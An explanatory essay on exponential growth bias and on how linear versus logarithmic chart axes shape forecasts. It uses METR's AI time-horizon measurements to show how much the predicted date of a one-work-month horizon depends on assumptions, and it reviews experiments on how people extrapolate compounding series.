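# How the Presentation of Trend Charts Affects Timeline Forecasts, and the Role of Numeracy

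## What does a trend chart ask of someone who must name a date?

A trend chart plots a quantity against time. Forecasters use it to judge when the quantity will first reach a certain level, such as the day an epidemic will fill the hospitals or the year artificial intelligence (AI) models will be able to do a certain kind of work. A timeline estimate is a forecast of the date by which a milestone will arrive, or of the probability that it will arrive by given dates.

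To estimate a date from a chart, a forecaster has to read values off it and then extend the trend past the last data point, which is harder. When a quantity compounds, people tend to underestimate its growth because they judge it as if it were closer to linear. Researchers call this exponential growth bias. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) cites earlier studies that documented the bias for plant growth, pollution, economic growth and financial decisions, but not for AI charts. No published experiment appears to have tested how different versions of an AI chart affect the dates people forecast, so applying this research to AI timelines is an inference.

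### Two kinds of growth, two kinds of axis

Linear growth adds the same amount in each equal period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Suppose two savers each start with 100 euros. One adds 10 euros a month to a jar, and the other leaves the money in an account that pays 10% a month. After one month both have 110 euros. After two years the jar holds 340 euros and the account about 985. So exponential growth need not be fast, and over a short period it can look just like linear growth.

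There are two common ways to state how fast something compounds. The growth rate, r, is the increase per period as a share of the current value. The doubling time, D, is the time the quantity takes to double. One converts into the other:

D = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, r is a fraction (9% is 0.09), and D is measured in the same time unit as r. Schonger and Sele used both forms in an experiment about an imaginary epidemic that starts with 974 cases. At 9% growth a day, cases double about every 8 days, and at 26% they double about every 3 days. (A common shortcut, dividing 70 by the percentage, gives 7.8 and 2.7 days, so it is less accurate at the higher rate.) The higher rate is less than three times the lower one, but after 30 days it produces 999,253 cases, compared with 12,923 at the lower rate.

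Saying that an epidemic grows 26% a day is about the same as saying that it doubles every 3 days. If people answer differently depending on which description they see, the difference is a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by presenting equivalent information, or an equivalent question, in a different way. Converting one description into the other takes numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including percentages, rates and probabilities.

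The scale of the vertical axis is another choice of presentation. On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so linear growth appears as a straight line and exponential growth as a curve that stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, while linear growth flattens. The slope of the straight line depends only on the doubling time, which is constant, so a reader can extend the line with a ruler.

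Reading the values is harder. The point halfway between the marks for 1 and 10 on a logarithmic axis is about 3.2, but a reader used to ordinary charts would guess 5.5. Avoiding such mistakes is part of graph literacy, the ability to read values and trends from charts and draw correct inferences from them.

### From a level to a date

Let y₀ be the value today and y the value after a time t. Under exponential growth with doubling time D,

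y = y₀ · 2^(t/D)

The exponent t/D is the number of doublings that fit into the period. A forecaster who must name a date needs the equation the other way round, with the level given and the time unknown. Call the threshold Y, divide both sides by y₀ and take the logarithm to base 2:

t = D · log₂(Y / y₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between today's value and the threshold, and D is the time each doubling takes. For linear growth by an amount a per period, the wait is (Y − y₀) / a periods.

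Under these formulas, if a forecaster gets the doubling time wrong, the predicted value is off by a factor that grows with the forecast period. The predicted wait to reach any threshold is off only by the same factor as the doubling time. Suppose a forecaster believes that the epidemic doubles every 6 days when it doubles every 3. After 6 days, the forecaster's case count is too low by a factor of 2. After 30 days, it is too low by a factor of 32, at about 31,000 cases instead of almost a million. The same forecaster would expect the count to take 60 days to reach that near-million, when it actually takes 30.

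A mistake about the level moves the date even less. If today's value or the threshold is off by a factor k, the date moves by D · log₂ k, where D is the doubling time, however far away the threshold is. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, relies on this reasoning in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced its best-known chart. METR claims that with a doubling time of around seven months, a tenfold error in the measurements would change the arrival date by only around two years. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each.

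### What METR's chart measures

The vertical axis of that chart shows the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. To measure it, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from software engineering and research that range from one second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Then they ran each AI model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve for the chance of success:

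p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which p equals 0.5. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which Kwa and colleagues found to be four to six times shorter, with almost the same doubling time (204 days, compared with 207). By the waiting-time formula, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability should name a date about 14 to 18 months later than one who accepts 50%, working from the same trend chart.

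The name "time horizon" misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the institute keeps its measurements, describes the horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success rates also vary between tasks of similar length, so 50% does not mean a coin flip on every task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in the original measurements. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

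The choice of axis matters a great deal here because the data cover such a wide range. Kwa and colleagues estimate a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for o3 (2025). On a linear axis 10 centimetres tall with o3 at the top, GPT-2 would sit 0.03 millimetres above zero, and a model with a one-minute horizon would sit less than a millimetre above it. Six years of measurements would look like a flat line followed by a jump. On a logarithmic axis running from GPT-2 to o3, the one-minute model would sit more than two fifths of the way up.

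### Two points, and a wait of 28 years or 18 months

In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised horizons from a larger set of tasks. This example uses two models from the AI company Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, had one of 320 minutes. The threshold is a horizon of one month of work, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours (10,020 minutes) because humans cannot work around the clock.

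The two dates are 273 days apart. A straight line through the points rises 260 minutes in that time, or 0.95 minutes a day. At that rate, the remaining 9,700 minutes take about 10,200 days, so the line reaches a work-month roughly 28 years after November 2025, in 2053.

Assuming a constant doubling time gives a different date. An increase from 60 to 320 minutes is a factor of 5.33, or 2.415 doublings, so each doubling took about 113 days. An increase from 320 minutes to a work-month of 10,020 minutes is a factor of 31.3, or 4.97 doublings. At 113 days each, these take about 562 days, or about 1.5 years, so the curve reaches a work-month in June 2027.

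Both dates come from arithmetic on two points, and neither is a forecast. The points also predate a correction that METR (2026) reported in March, when it fixed a modelling mistake. The fix lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If the later point fell by the full 20% and the earlier one did not change, the exponential answer would move from about 1.5 years to 1.9, and the gap between the two answers would barely change.

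The gap between the exponential and straight-line waits also remains after allowing for the large uncertainty in the measurements. METR gives confidence intervals of 32 to 106 minutes for the first model and 170 to 729 for the second. If we pair the ends of those intervals to get the slowest and fastest growth, the exponential wait ranges from about 7 months to 6.5 years, and the straight-line wait from 10 to 115 years. The two ranges do not overlap, even with these far-fetched pairings. The pairings are far-fetched because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, the errors of different models are highly correlated. A batch of tasks that happens to be easy makes every model look more capable, so the slope is better known than any single point.

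Two points cannot show whether growth is linear or exponential, since a line and an exponential curve can both pass through them exactly, but earlier data can distinguish the two. Extended backwards, the straight line reaches zero in late December 2024 and gives impossible negative horizons before that. The exponential curve extended back to March 2023 gives about 45 seconds for the first GPT-4, whose horizon METR measured at 3.5 minutes. That estimate is nearly five times too low because growth was slower in those years, but it is at least a possible value. METR also compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic fits for models from early 2019 to March 2025 and found the exponential by far the best.

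The next few months of data would have been a poor guide to which line was right, though. The two extrapolations end 26 years apart, but they start so close together that one noisy measurement cannot separate them. For February 2026, the straight line gives a horizon of six to seven hours, and constant doubling gives eight to ten. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 that month, and METR estimated its horizon at just under 12 hours on the full task set but 7 hours 11 minutes on the private tasks alone. A forecaster could have cited the first number in support of constant doubling or the second in support of the straight line.

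Someone who assumes exponential growth must still choose a doubling time, and the predicted wait until the trend reaches a given level is proportional to it. METR reports three doubling times, calculated the same way except for the year in which the fit begins. The table applies each of them to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes.

| Assumption | Wait from November 2025 to 167 hours | Date |
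|---|---|---|
| Straight line through the two points | 28 years | October 2053 |
| Doubling every 196.5 days (fit since 2019) | 2.7 years | July 2028 |
| Doubling every 130.8 days (fit since 2023) | 1.8 years | September 2027 |
| Doubling every 113 days (the two points) | 1.5 years | June 2027 |
| Doubling every 88.6 days (fit since 2024) | 1.2 years | February 2027 |

A forecaster must also choose where to start the extrapolation. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found a doubling time of 207 days. Extending that line gave a one-month horizon around mid-2029. Starting instead from o3's horizon of 110 minutes, with the same doubling time, gives December 2028, because o3 lay above the line. The half-year gap is small compared with the other differences, but a reader who extends the chart by eye makes this choice without noticing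 it.

The unit of the threshold is also easy to overlook. Someone who takes "a month" to mean a calendar month, about 730 hours, uses a threshold 4.4 times higher than a work-month. This adds eight months to the wait if the trend doubles every 113 days, and almost a century if it follows the straight line.

All the exponential dates assume that D stays constant, which past data cannot guarantee. Many processes follow an S-shaped logistic curve, which looks exponential early on but later slows and levels off. METR declines to fit such a curve to its data because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because with only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A forecaster who expects a slowdown needs evidence other than the shape of the line for why and when it will happen.

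## How badly do people extend a compounding series?

In 1975 Wagenaar and Sagaria published what was probably the first experiment on exponential growth bias. They showed people an index of pollution for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The numbers are powers of e rounded to whole numbers, so each is roughly 2.7 times the one before. If that growth continues, the index reaches 22,026. Nine out of ten subjects gave less than half of that.

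The typical answer was much lower still. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the formula that described the answers:

forecast = last value · (α · e^(βb))^n

Here b is the true exponent for one year (1 in this series) and n is the number of years ahead. A person who extends the series correctly has α = 1 and β = 1. For most subjects β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph, so they took account of at most a fifth of the exponent. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person extends the index as if it grew by a factor of 1.22 a year instead of 2.72, and forecasts about 400. With β at 0.04 the forecast is 181, not far above the last value shown. α reflects a person's willingness to give large numbers, and it accounted for most of the differences between people. If α is 1.1 instead of 1, the forecast of 400 becomes 650.

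Some subjects extended the series one year at a time instead of all at once. They used the same multiplier at every step, and it was always too small. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, Wagenaar and Timmers took this as the best evidence that people are right to multiply but use the wrong multiplier.

People who saw the curve as a straight line would forecast more than 400. The index rose by 93 in its last year, and adding 93 for each of the next five years would give 613. So the common explanation that people see a curve as a straight line doesn't account for a forecast as low as 400. People are also not bad at extending trends in general. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots, and they continued linear ones precisely and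 with little bias.

### Was 22,026 the right answer?

Wagenaar and Sagaria never told their subjects what rule had produced the numbers. Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, argued that without such a rule no continuation is "correct", so the exponential one has no better claim than whatever the subjects chose. It is easy to see the force of this by extending the same five numbers in different ways:

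| Rule | Value five years on |
|---|---|
| Add the average yearly increase (36.25) | 329 |
| Add the last yearly increase (93) | 613 |
| Extend the best-fitting quadratic curve | 955 |
| Extend the fourth-degree polynomial that passes through all five points | 4,353 |
| Keep the ratio constant | 22,026 |

The fourth-degree polynomial fits the printed numbers exactly, whereas the exponential misses slightly because of rounding, and the polynomial's forecast is a fifth of the "right" answer. Most people with some mathematics would prefer a constant ratio, which is a simpler rule, but that is a judgement about plausibility that the data alone do not establish.

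What the numbers stand for also matters. A 150-fold rise in pollution over five years would be extraordinary, and a subject who expected something to slow it down was not necessarily making a mistake. Wagenaar and Timmers addressed this in their own experiment by asking for the value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited". That wording rules out a slowdown from outside, but it doesn't specify the rule the series follows.

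The conditions also favoured low answers, at least in the follow-up experiments. Wagenaar and Timmers allowed 20 seconds for each problem, while Timmers and Wagenaar allowed 30 and told their subjects not to apply formal mathematical rules. These experiments therefore measured intuition under time pressure, and they provide little evidence of how people would do with more time and a spreadsheet.

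Jones's objection changes the apparent size of the 1975 error more than its direction. An answer of 400 is below four of the five continuations in the table, so most subjects underestimated the growth on almost any reading. But that answer is 55 times too low if the exponential is the standard, and only 2.4 times too low if the quadratic is.

The same difficulty affects AI charts, where constant doubling is also an interpretation of the data. A forecaster who gives a later date than constant doubling implies could be making an arithmetic error or assuming a different growth rule. Experiments can distinguish between the two by telling participants the rule, and several have done so.

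### When people know the growth rate

In a 1983 experiment that Jones describes, Keren told Canadian subjects that an object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and that inflation had been 70% a year and would stay at that rate. They had to predict the price 13 years later. The correct answer is 3 × 1.7^13, or about $2,971, but the median prediction was $20.70.

Jones's objection doesn't apply to this result, because the instructions left only one correct continuation. To fit the median answers, Keren had to replace the 13 years in the formula with 2.43, which makes β about 0.19, nearly the same as in 1975.

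The subjects in Keren's two later experiments came from Israel, where inflation had recently been high. Their answers were closer to the exponential than the Canadians' answers, though still below it. Jones interprets this as learning from experience, which seems reasonable, but other differences between Canadians and Israelis could also explain it.

Schonger and Sele ran a more recent test, using an imaginary epidemic with a stated growth rate. At 9% a day, the median answer for day 30 was 5,000 cases (the true figure was 12,923), and 65% of 116 respondents showed the bias. At 26% a day, the median was 15,000 (the true figure was nearly a million), and the share rose to 90% of 115. People made similar errors during a real epidemic. In March 2020, Lammers and colleagues gave Americans the number of coronavirus infections and the doubling time, and *Boosting the Understanding and Approval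 of Anti‐Corona Measures* cites their finding that people saw the growth in "largely linear terms". *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes an experiment in which 122 participants badly underestimated epidemic growth even though COVID-19 was in the news every day.

Keren's median subject was too low by a factor of 144. Since dates are less sensitive to such errors than amounts, a fairer comparison for timelines is to ask when the true series reaches the value that people gave:

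| Task | Typical answer | The series reaches it after | Share of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution index, 5 years on | about 400 (from the formula) | 1.0 year | 20% |
| Price at 70% inflation, 13 years on | $20.70 | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Cases at 26% a day, 30 days on (Schonger and Sele) | 15,000 | 11.8 days | 39% |
| Cases at 9% a day, 30 days on (Schonger and Sele) | 5,000 | 19.0 days | 63% |

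So the median respondent in the faster epidemic expected on day 30 the number of cases that would be reached on day 12. That is a serious error for a hospital, but it is a factor of 2.5 when measured in time, compared with a factor of 67 when measured in cases.

People cover a larger share of the period as the growth per period falls from 172% a year in the first row to 9% a day in the last. I would not rely on this pattern much, because it comes from four answers in three very different experiments. The comparison within the epidemic experiment is cleaner, since both questions used the same story and the same 30 days.

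The studies may differ too much for an average size of the bias to be meaningful. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, set out the plan for a systematic review of the epidemic experiments. Their search in January 2022 found 365 distinct records. They read 50 articles in full and kept 11. The methods and outcomes of those 11 varied so much that Berg and colleagues decided against a meta-analysis and planned to summarise the findings in words.

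### Three formulas for the error

It matters for timelines how people go wrong, because different mistakes about growth lead to very different mistakes about dates.

The economists Stango and Zinman applied the 1975 formula to household finance in 2009. They used one hypothetical question from the American Survey of Consumer Finances of 1977 and 1983, with no reward for a correct answer, and found substantial bias. More biased households had more short-term debt relative to their income, held less of their wealth in stocks and had lower net worth. These are correlations, but they suggest that the bias also appears outside laboratory puzzles.

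Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed a replacement with a single parameter. They imagine that a person splits the interest on an investment between two accounts, one that compounds and one that does not. Let A be the person's accuracy (Levy and Tasoff write α, which already has another meaning above), i the interest rate, T the number of periods and P the starting amount. The person then expects

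P · [(1 + A·i)^T + (1 − A)·i·T]

With A = 1, this is ordinary compound interest. With A = 0, it is simple interest, so the investment grows linearly. A dollar invested at 9% for ten years grows to $2.37, but someone who ignores compounding altogether expects $1.90.

Levy and Tasoff estimated A for each person in a representative sample of Americans, who answered financial questions online and earned more for accurate answers. About a third had an A of 0. The median was 0.53, and 96% were below 1. The median person expects about $2.02 from that dollar, according to the formula.

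This study is hard to dismiss because the bias persisted even though participants were free to use calculators, spreadsheets or the help of friends. Levy and Tasoff also showed some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, but it made no difference to their accuracy. Accuracy was unrelated to age or education. After allowing for income and other differences, people with full accuracy had saved 62% more than people with none.

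Levy and Tasoff object that the older formula makes a biased person wrong after one period, before any interest has compounded. With β at 0.2, someone who hears that prices will rise by 70% next year would expect them to rise by 11%, which is absurd. They also object that the formula cannot represent complete neglect of compounding, the pattern they found in a third of their sample. For shrinking assets, it implies that biased people overestimate what is left, but Levy and Tasoff found that they underestimate it. Finally, it does not predict that people think a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves them where they started, when they have lost 1%.

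These are good objections when the growth rate is known. The objections are weaker when people see only a series, because they then have to work out even the next period's rate themselves, and the subjects who went year by year got that rate wrong from the first step.

Levy and Tasoff's newer formula has its own problem with fast growth. Its lowest possible forecast is simple interest, which gives $30.30 in Keren's task. The median answer was $20.70, so more than half of the subjects gave a lower answer than the formula allows. The accuracy parameter, A, also changes with the growth rate. The median answers to Schonger and Sele's questions imply an A of about 0.5 at 9% a day and about 0.3 at 26%. The formula therefore works well for interest rates, but I would trust it less for anything that doubles every few periods.

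Jones proposed a third account, in which people perceive an accelerating series as a quadratic curve, the simplest polynomial that bends upwards. For the prices in Keren's task, the best-fitting quadratic gives $55.40 after 13 years, which is much closer to the median answer of $20.70 than the exponential is. Jones also found it implausible that people who know the price and the number of years would use other values in a formula they otherwise apply correctly. That seems right about how people think, but the formula could still describe their answers well.

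There is some evidence against polynomial models of people's forecasts in general. If people fitted a curve through every point they saw, more points should have raised their forecasts, but Wagenaar and Timmers found that 128 students gave lower forecasts when they saw more points. This finding doesn't count against Jones's version, which always uses a quadratic, but that version's prediction is still nearly three times too high in the case Jones uses to recommend it.

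To see what the formulas imply for dates, suppose that a quantity doubles every year and someone must say when it will have grown tenfold or a thousandfold. The table gives the waits in years:

| How the person extends the growth | Tenfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 3.3 | 10 |
| Levy and Tasoff's formula, A = 0.53 | 4.8 | 16 |
| The 1975 formula, α = 1, β = 0.2 | 17 | 50 |
| No compounding at all, A = 0 | 9 | 999 |

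Under the 1975 formula, forecasts of the time to reach a threshold are five times too long, whether the threshold is near or far. Levy and Tasoff's median person makes only a modest error, even for thousandfold growth. For the third of people who ignore compounding, the error depends almost entirely on how far away the threshold is. Their forecasts are less than six years late for tenfold growth and nearly a thousand years late for thousandfold growth.

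I calculated these waits using parameters from experiments that mostly asked people for amounts, not dates. The date a person gives may differ from the one their amounts imply. Timmers and Wagenaar asked one group for dates, using falling series, and the answers were more accurate than the formula predicted. I would therefore treat the table as a guide to which errors are possible, not as a forecast of what people would say about a chart.

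### Do people notice that their answers are wrong?

A forecaster who knows that intuition fails here can calculate instead. Most people do not seem to know it.

Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, put 14 questions about household finance to 76 business students at a German university. The students had covered compound interest in their first year and scored 9.3 out of 10 on average in a numeracy test. They first answered without a calculator, and their median answer to questions about future amounts was 54% too low. After each question, they gave the probability that their answer was within 10% of the correct one, and a scoring rule rewarded honest probabilities. These probabilities averaged 37%, but 8% of the answers were that close.

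The students then answered the same questions again with a calculator, which helps separate poor mental arithmetic from poor understanding. On the simplest questions, such as the future value of one investment, the share of answers within 10% of the correct value rose from 11% to 89%. These students knew the formula but could not calculate the answer in their heads. The hardest questions combined several sums that grew for different lengths of time, as in a savings plan with yearly contributions. The calculator raised the share on those questions only from 2% to 10%, and the students still thought they had a 59% chance of being right.

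Extending one trend to one threshold is like the simple questions, so a calculator should remove most of the error. But AI forecasters often combine several trends, and the second result is more worrying for them because a tool can raise confidence without improving accuracy much.

Levy and Tasoff measured overconfidence in a different way, by offering to sell people the correct answer. A risk-neutral person should be willing to pay up to the amount they expect to lose through a mistake. The participants' mistakes cost them $13.94 on average, but they offered only $5.76 for the correct answer, so they evidently thought their own answers were much better than they were.

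Cordes and colleagues seemingly found the reverse, as their students offered €8.52 on average to use a calculator that was worth €7.04 to them. But the other experiment sold the right answer, which removes every error, whereas a calculator helps only someone who knows what to type. The students' offers rose by just 8 cents for each extra euro of real benefit. They offered between €8 and €9 at every level of difficulty, although the calculator was worth €8.23 on the simplest questions and €1.62 on the hardest.

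Offers could range from €0 to €15, so the average was also close to the middle of the range, which is roughly what I would expect from people who had little idea what to offer. The direct measure of confidence is better evidence than the prices, and it is consistent with Levy and Tasoff's result.

### When the growth rate is itself uncertain

The examples so far assume steady growth, but real trends are uneven. This adds a second difficulty, because random growth that compounds produces an asymmetric range of outcomes.

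*Hidden skewness* (Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an investment that starts at 10,000 and, in each of 12 periods, either rises by 70% or falls by 60%, with equal chances. The average change is a gain of 5% a period, so the mean outcome is almost 18,000. But a rise followed by a fall multiplies the value by 1.7 × 0.4 = 0.68, a loss of 32%. With six rises and six falls, the investment ends at 989, which is the median outcome. The mean is far higher because of a few enormous gains.

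Participants bet on which of five ranges the final value would fall into and won €20 if they were right. The lowest range, up to 6,400, contains 80% of the outcomes, but only 6% of participants chose it. The most popular choice, at 43%, was the range from 12,800 to 19,200, which contains the mean. The average participant's expected winnings were €2, compared with €16 for the best choice.

Ensthaler and colleagues explain this with the same mistake as before. They suppose that people add percentage changes instead of multiplying them. Adding symmetric changes gives a symmetric result, so someone who does this has no reason to expect the mean and the median to differ. In the main experiment, 127 students in Berlin each predicted the most likely price of two out of four such assets after 12 periods. Every asset started at 100, and the most likely price was also the median:

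| Change per period (equal chances) | True median | Prediction if people add |
|---|---|---|
| +70% or −60% | 9.89 | 160 |
| +40% or −30% | 88.58 | 160 |
| +7.5% or +2.5% | 178.97 | 160 |
| +80% or +10% | about 6,000 | 640 |

The first three assets have the same average growth, and a person who adds expects 160 from each. That is too high for the two volatile assets and slightly too low for the calm one. In the last row, growth is strong, and the usual tendency to underestimate compounding dominates. Ensthaler and colleagues report that almost all the predictions about the direction of the errors held in their experiments. With high volatility, about 90% of participants overestimated the median. Participants also generally expected too narrow a spread of outcomes.

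So whether exponential growth bias makes people forecast too low depends on how strong the growth is compared with the fluctuations. I think AI trends are closer to the last row, because measures such as the time horizon have multiplied many times with few real reversals. The usual underestimate should therefore be the bigger problem.

Even when a trend is steady, uncertainty about its speed skews the distribution of future levels. If a quantity is equally likely to double every 4 months or every 8, after two years it will have grown either 64-fold or 8-fold, for a mean of 36-fold. A forecaster who compounds correctly but uses the average pace (4.5 doublings in two years) gets about 23-fold, which underestimates the mean.

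## Does a logarithmic axis lead to better forecasts?

People extend straight lines accurately, so a logarithmic axis, which turns exponential growth into a straight line, should remove most of their forecasting bias. The coronavirus epidemic prompted researchers to test this, and two experiments from April 2020 reached opposite conclusions.

### Two epidemic experiments that disagree

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler and colleagues showed each volunteer 20 charts of an imaginary outbreak. Each chart covered the first 20 days, and the volunteer had two minutes to predict the number of cases on day 30. The charts combined five growth rates, two kinds of axis and two vertical ranges. The researchers explained logarithmic axes to everyone beforehand.

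With a linear axis, people forecast far too few cases. With a logarithmic axis, their forecasts were about right for the slowest outbreak, which grew by an average of 31% a day. For the next slowest (34%), forecasts were better with the logarithmic axis than with the linear one. For the three faster outbreaks (36% to 38%), they were consistently better with the logarithmic axis only when compared with linear charts that had the taller vertical range.

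The taller range went up to 10,000 cases, as on a chart that also shows a country where the epidemic is further along. The shorter one stopped at 1,000, which suited the data up to day 20. On a linear axis, a count of 500 sits at 50% of the height when the range ends at 1,000, but at 5% when it ends at 10,000, where the curve looks almost flat. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 1, the same count moves from 90% of the height to 67%. In the faster outbreaks, the taller range made forecasts worse on the linear axis but made no difference on the logarithmic one.

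The same problem should arise on any linear chart that shows a distant threshold. Extending the axis to the threshold flattens the data, so the growth looks slower than on a chart that stops at today's value.

In the outbreaks the researchers constructed, the growth rate fell throughout, from 100% on the first day to between 22% and 29% on the last. On a logarithmic axis this slowdown bends the line downwards, so someone who laid a ruler along the last few days would forecast too many cases. An accurate forecast therefore doesn't prove that people extended the line correctly. They may have used too small a multiplier, as people usually do, and come closer to the right answer because growth was slowing. Hutzler and colleagues acknowledge that the falling rates made the task easier.

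Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, found that the logarithmic axis made forecasts worse. They showed 2,074 Americans a real chart of total coronavirus deaths in the United States up to 18 April, with either a linear or a logarithmic axis, and asked them to forecast the total for a week later. A forecast counted as accurate if it fell between about 49,200 and 62,600, the range given by a statistical model. The actual number was 54,256. Their regressions imply that 41% of people who saw the linear axis were accurate, compared with 30% of those who saw the logarithmic one. The logarithmic group tended to forecast too many deaths.

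The deaths were not growing exponentially by then. The total rose from 39,014 to 54,256 in the week, or by about 2,200 a day. The model behind the accurate range, an ARIMA (0,2,1), extends a series along a straight line and predicted 55,791, so an accurate forecast roughly continued the recent daily increase. This favoured the linear axis, just as exponential growth favours a logarithmic one. The experiment therefore provides little evidence against logarithmic axes for exponential trends, but it suggests that they can mislead people once a trend has slowed.

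Misreading of the axis could also explain why the forecasts were too high. If the axis has labels at 10,000 and 100,000, the true answer lies 73% of the way from the lower label to the upper one. Someone who finds exactly the right point on the chart but treats the space between the labels as linear would read it as about 76,000, which Romano and colleagues would class as unreasonable.

People had trouble reading the logarithmic axis. When Romano and colleagues asked which of two six-day periods had the larger increase in deaths, about 84% answered correctly with the linear axis and 41% with the logarithmic one. For an invented disease, which people could not have followed in the news, the figures were 92% and 10%.

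Romano and colleagues also conclude that the axis changes policy preferences, but their evidence is weaker. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for closing businesses, in how long they wanted businesses to stay closed, or in their willingness to wear masks. Differences appeared only after they adjusted for other variables, including how well people had understood the graphs. Because the axis itself had changed people's understanding, adjusting for understanding can create differences that the random assignment did not produce. In a Canadian experiment, Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that the axis had no effect on support for confinement (*Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*).

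### Reading a value and extending a trend

Perhaps a logarithmic axis makes it harder to read a chart but easier to extend the trend. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours*, tested this explanation on students in Vilnius. They analysed the answers of 95 students, who saw imaginary daily coronavirus cases in Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. About half saw a linear axis and the others a logarithmic one, and everyone answered the same five questions. Four of these had a fixed set of answers:

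| Question | Correct with linear axis | Correct with logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| Between which days did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| How did the gap between Spain and the Czech Republic change? | 93% | 54% |
| Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or like Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

In the question about day 6, the point lay halfway between the labels for 100 and 1,000. The right answer was 300, but many students who saw the logarithmic axis chose 500, as if the space between the labels were linear. The small tick marks between the labels evidently did not prevent the mistake.

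The next two questions are a less fair test of the logarithmic axis because they are about differences, which only a linear axis shows directly. Of the students with the logarithmic axis, 52% answered that Spain's cases had increased equally in both periods, which is wrong for the number of cases but matches the growth rate shown on the chart. To judge whether a doubling time is stable, a forecaster needs the ratio, which Melnik-Leroy and colleagues did not ask about. The same objection applies to the question about deaths in the American experiment.

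The question about the future path had only two options, so guessing would get half the answers right, and 60% with the linear axis is not much better than that. With the logarithmic axis, students could compare the slopes of the lines without reading any numbers.

In the fifth question, students had to give the number of Czech cases on day 10, which was 640. With the linear axis, the humanities students answered 282 on average and the computer science students 414. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues estimate that answers were 756 cases higher with the logarithmic axis, which puts the logarithmic average at about 1,100. The linear answers were too low by a factor of about 1.8, and the logarithmic ones too high by a factor of about 1.7. On these figures, the logarithmic axis reversed the error without making it much smaller, but a few very large answers can distort an average, so the typical student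 may have done better than this.

The type of task therefore explains the results well for recognising a trend, but less well for estimating a value from it. A numerical forecast requires both skills, because the forecaster has to extend the line and then read a value off the axis. This also helps to reconcile the two experiments of 2020, since Hutzler and colleagues taught people to read the axis before asking for numbers, while the American participants only saw a chart from a popular website.

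Melnik-Leroy and colleagues think it is better to overestimate than underestimate in an epidemic, where noticing the growth in time matters more than the exact number. In a timeline forecast, both errors matter. For example, someone who overestimates the level on a given day will expect the trend to reach the threshold too early.

### Who learns to read the axis

Before any training, the computer science students did not do significantly better than the humanities students on any of the five questions, although they were more confident and rated their mathematical ability higher. Among students shown the logarithmic axis, 62% of the computer science students misread the value for day 6 as 500, compared with 31% of the humanities students, but the groups' answers did not differ significantly.

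Each student then studied two slides about their type of axis. The slides for the logarithmic axis explained that each label is ten times the previous one and that the small tick marks are unevenly spaced. The students saw the data again, with more number labels and gridlines, and could change their answers. The table shows the results for the questions that students had struggled with on each axis.

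| Question and axis | Humanities, before and after | Computer science, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on day 6, logarithmic | 50%, 58% | 35%, 89% |
| Larger increase, logarithmic | 42%, 73% | 42%, 96% |
| Change in the gap, logarithmic | 50%, 54% | 58%, 89% |
| Average forecast for day 10 (correct: 640), linear | 282, 406 | 414, 615 |

With the linear axis, both groups improved by similar amounts on the question about the future path, from an average of 61% correct to 93%. Two slides therefore provided much of the benefit that the logarithmic axis had, at least on this question. The numerical forecasts of the computer science students with a linear axis ended up almost exactly right.

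Mathematical education seems to have helped students learn from the explanation more than it prevented mistakes before it. But the experiment had no control group, and the second chart was easier to read than the first, so some of the improvement may come from the extra labels or from seeing the same questions again. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that the slides may have worked only by prompting students to think more carefully. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because there were roughly 24 students in each combination of subject and axis.

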